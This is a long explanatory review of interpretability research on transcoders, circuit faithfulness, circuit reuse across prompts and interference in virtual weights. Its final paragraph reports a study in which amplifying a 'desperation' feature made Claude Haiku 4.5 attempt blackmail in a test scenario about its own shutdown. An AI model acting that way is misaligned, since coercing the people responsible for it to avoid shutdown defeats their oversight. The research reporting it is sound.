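relu(a − b − 1), relu(b − a − 1), relu(c − d − 1), relu(d − c − 1),

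and the second adds these up, subtracts 1 and applies another relu. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly but never used a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four combinations that make the statement true and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting graph shows a lookup table where the network has two steps. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the second step.

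The penalty favours the shortcut. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers has a total length of √16 = 4, while 16 separate features of length 1 add up to 16. The tanh further reduces the penalty for writing to extra layers. One suggested remedy is to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately. However, someone who tried this on transcoders for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active features were spread over the layers, so this part of the penalty may not be the main cause.

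The evidence from real language models is suggestive. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds also produced different graphs of how Gemma 2 2B completes a standard software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the graph from separate transcoders included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and in an invented licence it made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely. These results favour the second graph, but nobody knows the model's true circuit, and some of the steps in that graph could be artefacts too.

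One critic argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions, and asked for inputs on which the unfaithful copy gives the wrong output. Such inputs are easy to construct for the XOR network. A one-step version that adds up relu(a − b + c − d − 3) and three similar terms for the other true combinations agrees with the network on all 16 inputs. But at a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network outputs 1 and the one-step version outputs 0.

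The reply to the critic was that a circuit can predict outputs correctly without being a faithful explanation. For example, one program might multiply numbers by repeated addition and another by long multiplication. Both always give the correct answer, but a description of how one works is false of the other. A circuit that predicts well on the inputs that matter is therefore enough for someone who only wants to forecast outputs, but it doesn't show whether the model performed a particular intermediate calculation.

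### How faithful are transcoders for real models?

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared slopes directly in existing per-layer transcoders. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 means that two tables of slopes are proportional. The transcoder and the feed-forward layer they studied most closely in Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this agreement came from features that closely copied a single neuron of the original model, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. Given Olah's point about shared neurons, nobody should expect a score of 1, but keeping only the most active neurons did as well as the transcoder or better in late layers.

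The features that didn't copy a neuron were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other. They also found that the more a cross-layer transcoder's feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, which they take as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

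Other results are more favourable. Transcoders were much better than neurons at isolating specific two-word phrases. Removing the contributions of the neuron-like features involved in addition cut a Llama model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a model built so that the true parts of its feed-forward computation are known. The parts the transcoder found were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than those found by a sparse autoencoder, though this doesn't show that they were close in absolute terms.

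*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits through the model's own neurons instead of through a substitute that might be unfaithful. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders for building replacement models, but Shabalin and Piotrowski partly reversed that result by adding one trained linear correction. The corrected neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed its internal states less accurately. Tracing neurons removes the risk that a mechanism exists only in the transcoder, but it still relies on gradients from a single prompt.

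Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split a model's weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights. For each input, only a few parts should be necessary, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal does the most damage. This is a much harder test of the explanation than matching outputs on an intact run, but so far Bushnaq and colleagues have applied it only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

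## Can circuits be made to hold across all prompts?

Even a faithful circuit describes only the prompt it came from. To get a more general account, researchers can collect circuits from many prompts and keep the parts those circuits share, or read the connections between internal features directly from the model's weights, which are the same for every input. Collecting circuits helps only if similar prompts have similar circuits, and four studies from 2026 measured that similarity.

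### One task, several circuits

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings. Their tracing method, ACC++, runs on the original model and needs no transcoder. For each attention head that matters, it lists what earlier parts of the model added to the tokens' states and splits this into the directions the head responds to. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head stops attending to the token in question. The removed pieces, called signals, become the edges of the circuit.

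Franco and colleagues compared circuits using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. An edge counts as shared only if it carries the same signal in both circuits. Two circuits with 150 edges each, 100 of them shared, have a similarity of 100/200, or 0.5. By this measure, the circuits of GPT-2 Small split into two clean clusters, one for each order of the names. The circuits of Pythia-160M, another small model, formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

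In GPT-2, the same late head copies the correct name whether that name comes first or second, but it receives different signals in each case. If the correct name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the late head attends to that mark. If the correct name comes first, this mechanism can't work, and the late head relies on more general signals about parallel and repeated phrases.

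A language model wrote these descriptions. In GPT-2, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples significantly better than random text, compared with only 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

### Large parts recur and small parts don't

Li and Subramani (2026) asked in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* whether the same parts of a model recur across examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, with 1,000 examples of each task. They defined an example's circuit as the 10% of parts with the highest attribution scores, and a task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

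Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap compares the accuracy lost on a task from disabling its own circuit with the average loss from disabling another task's circuit. Li and Subramani computed both with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Parts in the circuit | Median reuse (EAP-IG / RelP) | Specificity gap in percentage points (EAP-IG / RelP) |
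|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Single neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent across examples, but disabling another task's circuit did almost as much damage as disabling the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but few of their neurons recurred from one example to the next.

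The size of the parts probably explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and feed-forward layers, so a tenth of them is 23. Under EAP-IG, over 90% of the parts in its task circuits are feed-forward layers, and the model has only 26 of those, so circuits for different tasks could hardly avoid overlapping. A tenth of the neurons is between 23,000 and 35,000, depending on the model. Typically only about a thousand of these belonged to the task's circuit, although disabling that circuit usually did considerable damage.

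The attribution method affected which circuit was found more than the task did. For heads and layers, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks had a similarity of 0.56. Using more interpretable units did not help much. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

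### Can different circuits do the same thing?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) kept the task the same and changed only the vocabulary. The model saw a series of unrelated words, then the beginning of the series again, and had to continue it. After "A B C D … A B C", the answer is D. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of them. Taking three samples for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits. The extraction method, ACDC, goes through the connections between heads and layers and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output.

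The average similarity between circuits ranged from about 0.8 in the smallest model to less than 0.4 in the largest. Circuits from the same band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and this difference was statistically reliable in every model. Someone who looked only at the edges could conclude that the models have special circuitry for rare words.

To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the other conditions, or 97% as much. Across the models, this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. Edges present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits'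 performance in every model except the smallest.

Even repeated extractions from the same band produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the others' test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues think that the model contains redundant routes to the answer and that small differences in the data determine which ones ACDC keeps.

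Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. The method was therefore checked on ten small transformers trained on two rules, with a cue at the start of each prompt showing which rule applied. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to look up the answer in a memorised table. In six of the models, separate tests confirmed that the rules relied on different parts of the model. In all six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist.

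### Why the studies seem to disagree

Franco and colleagues found different mechanisms for different prompts, while Bayat Makou and colleagues found one mechanism behind many circuits. The prompts explain part of the disagreement. Changing how common the words are leaves the copying rule unchanged, but swapping the names makes the "second item" cue useless.

The measures also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues treat everything that passes between two heads as a single edge, so they acknowledge that they could miss cases where the same heads exchange different signals. Franco and colleagues can detect such cases, but they did not test whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on another.

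Clean clusters don't prove separate mechanisms, because the frequency bands also reliably affected the edges without changing the computation. For name order in GPT-2, we have a further reason to believe in two mechanisms, since a signal for the second item can't pick out the first name. The wording clusters in Pythia are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. The low reuse of neurons in Li and Subramani's experiment could also reflect redundant routes, and a transfer test between examples would help settle whether it does.

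Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, propose that circuits share a core set of features and differ in the peripheral ones. They built attribution graphs for the score of a linear probe instead of for the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept from the model's internal state. They used 100 prompts for each of four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The features that best predicted a probe's score appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

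This measure favours finding a shared core. A feature that is rarely active can't predict much, so good predictors will tend to appear more often than random features. The ratio also doesn't show how much of each graph is shared. If a random feature appears in 2% of the graphs, one that appears ten times as often is still missing from 80% of them.

A common feature may not compute the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was equally active on positive and negative prompts. Palit and colleagues suggest that it detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment. Bayat Makou and colleagues' majority core is stronger evidence because they ran it on its own and measured its accuracy.

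### Reading connections from the weights

Collecting circuits always leaves open what the next prompt will show. The connections themselves are partly independent of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight from an internal feature s to a later feature t as

V(s→t) = (Σ wₛ,ₗ) · eₜ,

where wₛ,ₗ is what s writes at layer l, the sum runs over the layers between the two features, and eₜ lists the weights with which t reads the state. If s writes (1, 2) in total and t reads with weights (3, 1), then V is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. On every prompt, s directly adds 5 times its activation to the input of t at the same token, apart from the model's rescaling of its states. The part of an edge that attention carries still depends on the prompt.

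A table of all virtual weights would describe the direct connections between features across all prompts, but most of it would be misleading. Millions of features share a state of perhaps a few thousand numbers, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Any overlap between what s writes and what t reads produces a virtual weight, even if the two features are unrelated and never active together. These accidental connections are called interference.

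Training cannot remove all the unwanted connections between features that have to share too few dimensions. Suppose 100 features have to pass through 20 dimensions, and each should connect only to itself, with weight 1. The ideal table of weights has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. But the table also has to equal WᵀW, where W compresses the 100 features into 20 numbers, so at most 20 of its eigenvalues can differ from zero. If the diagonal is all 1s, the eigenvalues add up to 100, and their squares add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. That is also the sum of the squares of all the entries. The diagonal contributes only 100, so the squares of the other 9,900 entries add up to at least 400, which gives those entries a typical (root mean square) size of at least 0.2.

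Ameisen and colleagues saw this in their 18-layer model. One feature makes the model name a game, and many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games.

### Correcting for co-activation

To reduce interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result TWERA, for target-weighted expected residual attribution:

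TWERA = V(s→t) · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations and E is the average over a large collection of text. The fraction is the average activation of s, with more weight on tokens where t is strongly active.

| Pair of features | Virtual weight | Average source activation when the target is active | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active together | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
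| Source always switches the target off | −5 | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 5 that the model never uses drops out of the ranking, while a weight of 0.5 that it often uses gets a score of 1. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections this way, many more of the top ones made sense. The connections with large raw weights that already made sense, such as one involving a feature for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

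A simpler version, ERA, averages the direct contribution over all tokens, much like averaging attribution graphs. It gives low scores to targets that are rarely active. If the target in the second row is active on one token in a thousand, ERA is 0.5 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.001, while TWERA, which divides by the target's average activation, is still 1. Since V is fixed and activations are never negative, contributions can't cancel in either average the way slopes did when researchers averaged local explanations.

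However, the correction makes the weight depend on the data again. Suppose the model is run on a new kind of text in which the first pair is active together, with an average source activation of 1. The pair's TWERA rises from 0 to 5, although the model has not changed. A ranking by TWERA therefore holds only for text that resembles the collection used to compute it.

The third row shows that TWERA misses inhibition. A source that always switches its target off is never active together with it, so the connection gets the same score as one that the model never uses. Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small virtual weights had a high TWERA. In those cases, the ranking mostly reflects which features occur together rather than how strongly the weights connect them. TWERA also leaves out everything that attention carries from other tokens.

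### Two-digit addition

Another way to avoid interference is to study a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues used all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least ten of the prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them, without correcting for co-activation.

In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, or about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion pairs in the model's largest transcoder. Most connections in the smaller set were readable. Some features detect one of the two numbers, or just its last digit. They feed lookup features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features feed features for the sum, and some of them directly promote answers that end in the right digit.

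The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows an example of this pattern. The model seems to add by running several rough methods in parallel rather than following a single procedure, and almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

Researchers judged connections here by whether a person could make sense of them, which does not measure fidelity. Addition is also unusually easy to check, because researchers can run every possible prompt and plot each feature's activation on a grid of a and b. They can't do this for most language model tasks because they can't list all the prompts.

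### Interference in a toy model

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, so that they could study interference where the right answer is known. They consider two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the weight the network would have if it had room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

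The real weights were clearly positive in both the original network and a second one trained from a different random start, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. Retraining could therefore show which weights are interference, though it would take a lot of compute for a large model.

In this first toy model, real weights were mostly larger than interference weights, so the two could be separated by ignoring the small ones. This is harder in actual language models, so Olah and colleagues built a second version with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated pattern of connections, in which the two kinds of weights overlap in size. They then compared several ways to find the real weights that need little compute, including raw size and target-weighted attribution. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much of the total benefit each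 method recovered instead of how many real weights it found.

They call their results preliminary and ask readers to treat every claim with low confidence. They suspect that interference may be the main obstacle to global circuit analysis, and they say they studied attribution graphs primarily to avoid it. They think safety research can probably ignore interference weights but are not fully convinced. One hypothesis they mention is that these weights are a cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail. If so, a connection that never matters on ordinary text could matter a great deal on an input chosen to exploit it.

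*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applies a learned ranking to the 128-by-128 table of weights in a toy model of this kind. The test keeps the highest-ranked weights unchanged, sets the rest to zero and measures the loss. This accounts for interactions between weights, which removing one weight at a time does not. With the best ranking, the pruned model had a lower loss than the full model, which is direct evidence that some of the removed weights had been increasing the loss.

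### Every connection in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, trained on real text. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder, plus an error term, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

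In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so on those data this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because the direct route, attention and the feed-forward layer each give it a fairly high score, although none of them ranks it first on its own.

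Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so harmful weights have negative values. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)],

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. With s = 1, a weight of 5 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.00125. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.125, a hundred times as much. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never a plausible continuation. Ranked by effectiveness, "E" came second among the connections from "IN", and "utions" fell about a thousandfold below the top.

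Unlike TWERA, the effectiveness score for connections to internal features also covers inhibition. One feature in the tiny model responds almost only to line breaks in computer code. Attention gives it a similar signal on line breaks and on other blank space, but strong negative weights from the other blank space cancel that signal there. A method based only on features and tokens that are active together would miss the inhibition that makes this feature selective.

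The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to whether it was helpful or harmful, since both kinds occurred at every size. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the two kinds were mixed in the middle of the effectiveness ranking. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

Removing 85% of the weights still leaves about 50 million, far too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though mostly only slightly. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all the weights provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model, and the estimate ignores interactions between weights.

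Turner and colleagues suspect that solving this will take a different set of basic units for the model rather than better filtering. If many tokens behave alike because they belong to the same language or part of speech, one connection between groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Nobody has yet found such units, even for this one-layer model.

### Telling similar features apart

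Virtual weights can be useful without a complete wiring diagram. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote similar output tokens. Both are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass, but only suppressing the second changes the answer, from "Green" to "Red".

TWERA shows why. The first feature connects mainly to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and the second to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers then predicted that the first feature would matter when they asked the model for the numerical code for green. Suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

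For a broader test, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the features in each group using different kinds of information. The score is 0 if the right feature always ranks first, and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
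|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text, plus its connections by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than chance when it used only the text that activates each feature, which is the usual basis for labelling a feature. The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but even the best score was much closer to chance than to perfect, and ten groups are a small sample.

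The researchers also applied the method to features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In a test scenario, the model learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible, which it normally refuses to do. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of just discussing it. Amplifying that feature made the model attempt blackmail, while amplifying the others did not.
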